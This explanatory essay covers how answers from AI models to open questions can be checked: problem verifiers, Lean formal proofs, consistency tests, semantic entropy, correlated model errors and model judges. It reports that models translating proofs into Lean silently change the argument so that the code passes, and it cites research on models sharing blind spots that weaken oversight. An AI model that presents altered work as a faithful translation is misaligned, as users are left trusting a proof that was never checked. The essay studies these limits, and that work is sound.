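In some of the problems, the model has to find an object that nobody has found, and a checker tests every property the object must have. In others, it has to improve on a published record, such as by finding a denser packing, and a checker computes the density and compares it with the record. In most, it has to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate. In one of these, the number is an integral whose value is about 1.77425. The checker evaluates the model's formula and compares the result with the integral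 to as many as 20 digits.

Agreement to 20 digits is evidence that a formula is right, but it isn't proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to 20 significant digits but falls short of it by less than a trillionth. If a model tried a billion unrelated formulas, the chance that one would match 20 digits by accident would be about one in 100 billion. That calculation doesn't rule out near misses that have a mathematical reason, as the one with 163 does. Wang and colleagues call such answers high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them. They also use a language model to screen out formulas that use forbidden operations, so part of the check depends on a model's judgement.

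Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a similar collection from a research organisation that studies AI progress. At the end of July 2026 it had 50 problems, each with its own checking program, or verifier. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch AI credits the solution to AI for now, but may revise this if it learns that the people supplied important ideas. Whoever found the matrix, the verifier only has to compare its 222,778 pairs of rows.

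Most of the verifiers are harder to write, and the people who write them make mistakes. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers' recall was too low, meaning that they "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". One problem was about surfaces with many singular points and the other about knots that a single crossing change can untie. In September it removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample existed that was small enough for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a safeguard against verifiers that accept wrong answers. An answer that passes a verifier counts in the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

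The larger limit is that most open questions can't be answered with an object, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They report Epoch AI's own estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems have no solution of the required kind. The Goldbach conjecture fits the format only if it is false, since a single even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would then refute it. Checking that number could still be slow. Programs have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so a counterexample must be larger, and a computer that tried a billion primes a second would need about a year and a half to confirm one by trying every prime up to half its size. If the conjecture is true, no number can prove it. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built their own test on formal proofs.

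### How a computer checks a proof

Here is a small formal proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It is written in Lean so that a computer can check every step.

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The two-line statement introduces a real number x, gives the name h to the assumption that x is at least −1, and gives the conclusion to be proved. The proof begins with "have", which introduces the claim that the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The word "ring" calls a program that proves identities like this by algebra. The next line substitutes the new expression for the old one. The last line uses the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Here (x − 1)² is non-negative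 because it is a square, and x + 1 is non-negative because of h.

Programs like "ring" are complicated and may contain bugs, but users don't have to trust them or the language model that wrote the proof. Each program must output a full proof made of elementary steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks those steps against the rules of Lean's logic. If "ring" wrongly equated the expression with (x − 1)(x + 1)², the kernel would reject the proof. Users do have to trust the kernel, since a bug there could let a false theorem through. Programmers have written independent kernels as a safeguard, and the Lean Kernel Arena runs such kernels on a shared set of tests.

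The kernel needs no ground truth, so it works the same way whether experts have known the theorem for centuries or don't know whether it is true. This makes it unusually good at catching extrapolation errors in a proof. Lean would reject the faulty step in the engineer's Goldbach argument, because a list of cases where the conjecture holds doesn't prove it for every case.

Someone who receives a proof from a stranger, or from a model, must also make sure that it proves the right theorem. The organisation that develops Lean maintains a program for this called Comparator. The recipient writes one file with the statement, and the other party supplies a second file with the statement and its proof. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, a submission that passes has these properties:

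- It proves the identical statement. Comparator also compares the definitions that the statement depends on.
- It uses only the axioms that the recipient has permitted, usually Lean's three standard ones.
- The kernel accepts it when Comparator replays the proof from scratch.

The guarantee holds only if the recipient's own file and the libraries it uses are trustworthy, the kernel is correct, and the software that isolates the submitted file works. Some questions leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as the value of an unknown number. According to the documentation, these answers need a further check, possibly by a person, that the solver has filled in the definition as intended.

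### What "verified" can mean

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean, "which all but guarantees its correctness". That sentence runs together three questions:

1. Has anyone proved the formal theorem?
2. Does the formal theorem say what the original question asked?
3. Does the formal proof follow the written argument?

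Lean's kernel can verify a proof of a formal theorem, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, a translator formalizing the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers might write "prime" instead of "odd". The resulting theorem is true and has a valid proof, so Lean will accept it.

Formal statements often contain mistakes, even when experts write them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems, that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. They have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended meaning.

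Sometimes the original question is flawed. Erdős asked whether certain polynomials of degree k take infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If every value of a polynomial is divisible by 2^(k−2), for example, the answer is trivially no. A number theorist would exclude that case without mentioning it, but a Lean statement has to exclude it explicitly, so the contributors improved the wording of the original problem.

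The contributors look for such mistakes by proving simple facts about each new definition and by running automated provers on the open problems. When a prover succeeds, the problem has usually been misstated. But running provers finds only mistakes that make a problem easier, so it would miss a slight error in the statement of a conjecture that is still hard.

The damage can be much worse when models also write the statements. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and reported that none was accurate. Meta had relied mostly on other models to check that the translations were faithful.

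### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a formal proof follows the written argument. Their simplest example uses the cubic above. The written proof says that x³ − x² − x + 1 has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, and therefore

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1. The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The double root is at 1, so the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The proof's final step fails too, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

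They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean code that compiled. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation. Anyone who saw only the written proof and heard that Lean had accepted its "translation" would conclude that the written proof was correct.

A model translating a written proof into Lean will typically write a version, run it, and revise it until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't compare the finished proof with the original. If the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by departing from the argument. Models can also depart from correct arguments. When Bastounis and colleagues gave a model a valid proof about symmetric matrices, it returned a shorter proof that skipped a step.

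### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, with a written version and a Lean formalisation. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that its agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise it in Lean. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page written proof to be technically correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

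There is good evidence that the formal theorem matches the official problem. *Formal Conjectures* explains that OpenAI took the statement from that collection and changed only technical details such as notation. A solver who uses someone else's statement has less opportunity to make the problem easier by accident. The statement covers two of the problem's four alternatives, both of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid.

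The formal proof, however, does not follow the written one. One of the differences that Bastounis and colleagues found is in an estimate for the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known periodic function of two variables, N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The estimate limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives:

written proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

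The double bars with a subscript r stand for the largest value of the function or any of its derivatives up to order r. The written proof therefore needs four more derivatives of F than it gives for φ, and the Lean proof needs five more.

The numbers come from splitting F into waves. A limit on m + 4 derivatives of F means a wave of frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ can magnify the wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the sum over all waves is finite if the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 instead, so it requires a limit on one more derivative.

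The Lean proof therefore establishes a weaker estimate than the paper's. This need not affect the final theorem, because F has derivatives of every order and the Lean proof needs only the weaker estimate. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere, perhaps on a function with only four derivatives, cannot cite the Lean proof in support.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the effect of pressure, which is part of an argument that two solutions must be the same. The bound in the written proof depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The written proof also cites a published theorem about a family of operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof avoids that theorem by using an easier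 fact and a different inequality.

They claim only that the Lean proof does not show OpenAI's written proof to be right, not that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. The comparison is far from complete. It presents two discrepancies, which GPT-6 Astra helped to document, and the group says checking each one by hand was delicate and very time-consuming. They expect similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but have made only a preliminary examination of it.

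OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, and told the Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean just the main theorems. This explanation is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a flow can break down. But if there are two proofs, a computer has checked the one that hardly anyone will read, and people still have to check the 166 pages that mathematicians hope to learn from. An extrapolation error in one of the paper's intermediate steps could go unnoticed even though the final answer is right.

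### A limit on every translator

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee faithful translations in every case, so a better model could not either. Their example is a textbook whose author lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in ten variables, n and x₁ to x₉. The author picks one and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which no natural numbers x₁ to x₉ make the polynomial zero. The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

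The identity is school algebra, but it refers to something only if s exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, s doesn't exist, because for every n, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 makes the polynomial zero, whatever the other variables are. Lean would still accept a careless translation, because by convention it defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and hold that a faithful translator would have to refuse.

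To do that reliably, the translator has to know whether s exists. The group proves that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial on the list. The task would remain impossible even with a machine that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can solve. More elaborate definitions of s make the task harder still, with no limit on how hard it can get.

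The result assumes that the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n, and that a single algorithm handles every polynomial and always replies with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". Arguably, it also does not apply to one that adds "assuming that s exists" to the statement, though it is debatable whether that translation is still faithful.

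The group's informal summary, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", therefore makes the theorem sound more discouraging than it is. Mathematicians have no general method for these definitions either, but they still translate papers. The theorem doesn't establish how often a translator will fail on ordinary mathematics, and a simpler explanation for the Navier–Stokes mismatch is that a model whose output only has to pass Lean's checks doesn't have to stay close to the text.

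### Translating a proof sentence by sentence

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, try to make models stay close to it. Their system, PISTIS, translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean and requires the result to meet five conditions:

- The pieces into which the system cuts the written proof add up to the whole text, in order.
- Each piece makes a single claim.
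- The formal version of each claim, and of each assumption behind it, says the same thing as the text.
- The formal claims appear in the same order as the written ones.
- If a sentence cites an earlier theorem, that theorem appears in the formal proof before the claim it supports.

Scripts check that the text is complete and in the right order, and that the citations are in place. A person or a language model judges whether each piece makes one claim and whether its translation is accurate. After these checks, the system fills in the missing details between the claims, and it may not change the claims to make this easier. A faithful translation of the faulty cubic proof would have to keep the line with the wrong factorisation, and the system would get stuck there.

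When PISTIS can't prove a step, it tries to prove the opposite or find a counterexample. In one test, a model had written an invalid proof that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. One step in it was that a certain angle is a right angle, and PISTIS proved that this doesn't follow. PISTIS also marked 52 gaps and mistakes in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Two were wrong references in the English edition, one of which cited the method for halving an angle where Euclid halves a line.

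Fourteen researchers and students compared PISTIS's proofs with those of an earlier project, without knowing which was which, and preferred PISTIS's in 62 per cent of comparisons. This is encouraging, but Mao and colleagues have tested the system only on geometry, and Euclid's proofs are short and readers have studied them for more than two thousand years. They also note that a translation can meet all five conditions and still miss what the author meant. Someone still has to judge whether each formal sentence matches the written one, but comparing two sentences is much easier than comparing two 166-page arguments, and mistakes are easier to locate.

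### Fields that formal proof does not reach

Formal proof does not yet cover all of mathematics. Stating a problem in Lean requires definitions of everything the problem mentions, and Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks many of these definitions. More than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are from number theory and combinatorics, while only 180 are from algebraic geometry, a very large field. A proof may also rely on published theorems that nobody has put into Lean, and translating it then requires proving those too. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, although Wiles's written proof already existed. These obstacles are practical, and will probably shrink as models write more of the missing definitions and proofs.

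The obstacle in the natural sciences is different, because a formal proof cannot establish that its assumptions hold in the physical world. Lean could show that the engineer's beam formula follows from the standard equation for bending, but not that her beam obeys that equation. Further formalisation would not reveal that the building is on fire. Physicists already rely on Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements. If OpenAI's unreleased proof is correct, it gives the theory a rigorous mathematical foundation, but the evidence that the theory describes real particles will still come from experiments.

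Lean can check whether a forecast of sea levels or a claim about why Rome fell follows from its assumptions, but most of the doubt is about the assumptions themselves. Philosophers could formalise the argument that adding a happy person makes the world better, and Lean might confirm that the conclusion follows from four premises. Someone who rejects the conclusion would then have to reject at least one of the premises, but Lean could not help them decide which.

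## Consistency tests and agreement between models

When a question allows neither a certificate nor a formal proof, a user can still ask several related questions and compare the answers. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent probability that a treaty will take effect by 2040, and in a separate conversation gives a 55 per cent probability that it won't. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, but they must add up to 100 per cent. The model's answers add up to 115 per cent, so at least one is too high, and their combined error is at least 15 percentage points.

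A model that gives a claim a probability of 60 per cent and its negation 40 per cent passes the test, but the right figures could still be 10 and 90. A model that answers 50 per cent to everything also passes. The test can therefore show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and it can't show that the answers are right.

### Formulas that must reduce to a known law

Physicists test new formulas in a similar way. Suppose an astronomer asks a model for a law of gravity that would explain why stars far from the centre of a galaxy move faster than expected. The model proposes

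F = (Gm₁m₂/r²) × (1 + r/r₀)

where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and r₀ is 10,000 light years. Newton's law is the part before the multiplication sign. It works extremely well in the solar system, so any new law has to give nearly the same results there. This one does, because r is tiny compared with r₀. Even at Neptune's distance from the Sun, the two laws differ by less than one part in ten million. If the model had written r₀/r by mistake, the force on Neptune would come out about 20 million times too strong, and the astronomer could reject the formula without knowing the right one.

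But a formula with (r/r₀)² in place of r/r₀ passes the same test. At 100,000 light years, the original formula gives 11 times Newton's force and the squared version gives 101 times. Checking the limiting case can't show which formula is right, or whether either is.

Some limiting cases are also more useful than others. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) discusses an object falling through a fluid whose drag is proportional to the object's speed. The final speed is mg/k, where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity and k the strength of the drag. This speed correctly grows without limit as g does, but so does the speed given by the wrong formula mg/2k. It is harder to choose a bad units check than a bad limiting case, but mg/2k passes the units check too.

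### From software testing to chess

The software testers Weyuker described could compare two programs or look for impossible outputs. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu described another option, metamorphic testing, in which the tester runs one program on several related inputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37.2 degrees still knows that it equals the sine of 142.8 degrees. If the program returns 0.605 for one and 0.615 for the other, it has a bug. A wrong program can still pass this test, for example if it always returns 0.

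In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied consistency tests to questions whose answers people don't know. They began with chess because programs play it so well that no person can say how a difficult position should be evaluated. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent.

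A position's rating should also stay about the same after the program's recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, that move cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68 per cent to zero. When the program searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events and counted strong violations, meaning those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

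| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three rules but not on the last, which involves four separate answers. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its negation failures fell to 2.9 per cent, but its rewording failures rose to 17.3 per cent.

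The researchers' third subject was law, where people often disagree about the right decision. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records and had it decide again. For 78 suspects (5 per cent), it refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

Fluri's group chose rules that must always hold, so nearly every violation they found was a real mistake. Everyday language rarely allows such strict rules. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that three models tested on 36 relations failed 18 per cent of the time on average. The researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, and only about 62 per cent were real faults, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). A reworded question may mean something slightly different, and then the model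 is right to change its answer.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Passing a consistency test doesn't prove that a particular answer is right, but models that pass more often might still be right more often. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten rules of probability and questions about events that had happened too recently to be in the models' training data.

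They measured violations by imagining a bet. A forecaster that gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that party wins. Somebody who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The measure is the profit that a bettor could guarantee in a market with a particular set of trading rules. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, this profit is

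−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p and q add up to 1, the profit is zero. For 50 and 60 per cent it is about 0.01, which the group used as the threshold for a violation. For 89 and 1 per cent, whose sum is also ten points away from 100, it is about 0.06, because the same gap matters more when an event is nearly certain. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule on more than half of the question pairs.

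The group compared the violations with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B) were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Violations of the negation rule were a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The negative correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions.

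The difference may arise because the conditional rule is harder to satisfy by accident. The model that always gives 50 per cent passes the negation test but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. However, the group tested only a few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two rules did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent with the other rules.

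Newer work confirms that making forecasts consistent does not always make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, collected forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search and tried several ways of repairing them. Replacing the forecasts with a nearby consistent set removed every consistency violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. When a language model without special training repaired the forecasts, it also removed every violation but made the score 4.0 per cent worse.

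Training a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together worked best. It improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and reduced consistency violations by 82 to 90 per cent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 per cent. The reasoning may help because it can show which forecast to change, whereas a violation shows only that at least one forecast is wrong.

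### Harder tests for current models

The best current models pass most simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore tested seven of them on a rule that requires an intermediate judgement. For example, a model might have to judge whether a claim is true from a report by a source that may be careful or careless. Suppose it says that there is a 70 per cent chance that the source is careful, and that the claim is 90 per cent likely to be true if so and 40 per cent likely if not. Then it should give the claim a probability of

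0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

If the model gives 60 per cent when asked directly, its answers conflict. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one to fit another.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions, so they weren't just random variation.

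He had built the problems himself, so he knew the right probabilities. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. But even when the conflict was negligible, the direct answers were typically off by about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent. The test is therefore better at identifying unreliable answers than at confirming reliable ones.

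Consistency may also become poorer evidence of accuracy if models are trained to pass consistency checks, because they could overfit to the checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several projects that have trained models to give more coherent probabilities.

### Asking the same model again

A simpler check is to ask one model the same question several times. If it gives different answers, at least some are wrong. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers that imply each other and then measuring how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

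semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03.

In one example, a model sometimes gave the right target for a cancer drug and sometimes a similar protein variant. High semantic entropy, which means that repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, is a warning sign for such answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while entropy calculated from the wording alone scored 0.69. The models tested were small or are now old, but the method needs no answer key or training examples.

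Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, and state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Extrapolation errors are often systematic. A model that has learned the doubling rule for points on a circle will wrongly answer 32 for six points every time, so the entropy will be zero. Consistency checks can miss this error too, because the model's answers will agree with each other. It will give twice as many regions for six points as for five, and twice as many for seven as for six.

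In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often a model's unanimous answers are wrong in medicine. They sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4 per cent). On a set of expert-level questions, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

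They then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14 to 26.5 per cent of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of its correct ones. The difference is useful, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. The method also relies on a library of medical documents that might contain the counter-evidence, and for a question beyond expert knowledge, nobody may have written that evidence yet.

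### What three agreeing models can show

Different models might not share a systematic mistake, so a user could ask several and trust the answers on which they agree. Suppose three models each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 343 questions (0.7³) and all three wrong on about 27 (0.3³), so about 7 per cent of their unanimous answers (27 out of 370) will be wrong. If the models always make the same mistakes, they will agree on all 1,000 questions and be wrong on 300, so asking three is no better than asking one.

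Now suppose the questions are harder and each model is right only 30 per cent of the time:

| Each model is right | Unanimous answer wrong, independent errors | Unanimous answer wrong, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 7% | 30% |
| 30% of the time | 93% | 70% |

In the second row, independence makes agreement more misleading. A majority vote doesn't help either, because it would be right on only about 22 per cent of the questions. With independent errors, the three models agree on 370 of the 1,000 questions in both rows, so the user can't tell which row applies without knowing how accurate the models are on such questions.

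Agreement between models is better evidence of correctness when a question has many possible answers. Suppose three models are each right only 30 per cent of the time, and each wrong model picks at random from 100 wrong answers. All three will almost never choose the same wrong answer, so a unanimous answer is wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) notes more generally that a confident wrong consensus requires most of the votes to go to one particular wrong answer. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so no level of agreement guarantees that the majority is right. Asking for a number or a formula instead can make agreement more informative, provided that the models' mistakes are spread across many different answers.

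### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that get the same question wrong choose different wrong answers. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public comparison of models, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a similar comparison run by Hugging Face. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13 per cent.

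Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes. More accurate models also tended to share more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Two models with high accuracy will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

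similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models are each right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four options and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 49 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3 per cent, so they will agree on 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, the similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

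Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers warn that people may rely more on models to check other models just as the models' blind spots become more alike.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Some answers counted as shared mistakes may also be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong, and accurate models are especially likely to share those. Neither study examined open questions. But shared errors make counting votes less reliable whether models agree because they trained on the same text or because the wrong answer is tempting.

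In a later test with 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but without the answer key no one could have told which model was right on a given question, or which was best overall. Choosing models from different providers may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers and found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same provider.

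Agreement is still useful in established fields. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions. Giving the models a system for looking up information increased their agreement on 106 questions, and the majority was right on 95 of those and wrong on 11. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that consensus helps to the extent that models make different mistakes. Consensus cannot remove the "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect those errors, so measuring the floor requires questions with known answers.

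### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Some methods use agreement to estimate how accurate each model is. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for observers who classify the same cases when nobody has the right answers. A simplified version uses three models and yes/no questions, and assumes that the models' errors are independent and equally common whether the right answer is yes or no. Let model 1's accuracy be (1 + e₁)/2, so that e₁ is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Models 1 and 2 then agree with frequency

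(1 + e₁e₂)/2

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and models 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. Then e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32 and e₂e₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64. If e₁ is 0.8, model 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same method gives 80 per cent for model 2 and 70 per cent for model 3, without a person having to answer any of the questions.

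But e₁ could also be −0.8. The models would then be right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and would agree with each other exactly as often as if e₁ were 0.8. To rule this out, the user has to assume that the models do better than guessing. That is reasonable for routine questions, but for open questions it is part of what the user wants to find out.

Dawid and Skene's full method lets each model have different error rates for the two answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that the method needs at least three informative sources whose errors are independent given the true answer, and an assumption about whether their answers tend to be right or reversed. If the errors are not independent, the estimates can be badly wrong. For example, three copies of a model that is right 30 per cent of the time always agree, so the formula above gives each an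 accuracy of 100 per cent.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) presents a method that doesn't assume independence. It uses many neural networks, a set of old cases with known answers and a set of new cases without them. On many datasets, the networks' accuracy on new cases is linearly related to their accuracy on old ones. The researchers found that when this happens, agreement between pairs of networks on new cases usually has nearly the same linear relation to their agreement on old ones. Measuring agreement doesn't require known answers, so a user can find the line from agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the new cases.

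In a simplified example, pairs that agree on 90 per cent of old cases agree on 80 per cent of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80 per cent of old cases agree on 65 per cent of new ones. Both fit the line

new = 1.5 × old − 55

If accuracy follows the same line as agreement, a network that is right on 86 per cent of the old cases should be right on about 74 per cent of the new ones. This method outperformed earlier ones in the researchers' tests, though they don't claim that the pattern is universal. A user can check whether the agreement figures lie on a line, but needs the correct answers to check whether accuracy follows it. Garg's group proved that some untested assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

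The assumption fails when every network has learned the same wrong rule. A hundred networks that all learned the doubling rule would agree on every circle, even though their accuracy would fall from 100 per cent to zero at the sixth point.

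## Model judges, critics and debate

Comparing models' answers can't expose a mistake that every model makes, but a reader who examines the reasoning might notice it. Experts can't read thousands of answers this closely, so researchers have used language models to do it.

Model judges could work even on questions that no model answers reliably, if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Mathematicians can find a false step in an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true, and perhaps models can too. But if the answer is only "yes", with no argument to check, judging it is as hard as answering the question.

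### How the UQ project chose its questions

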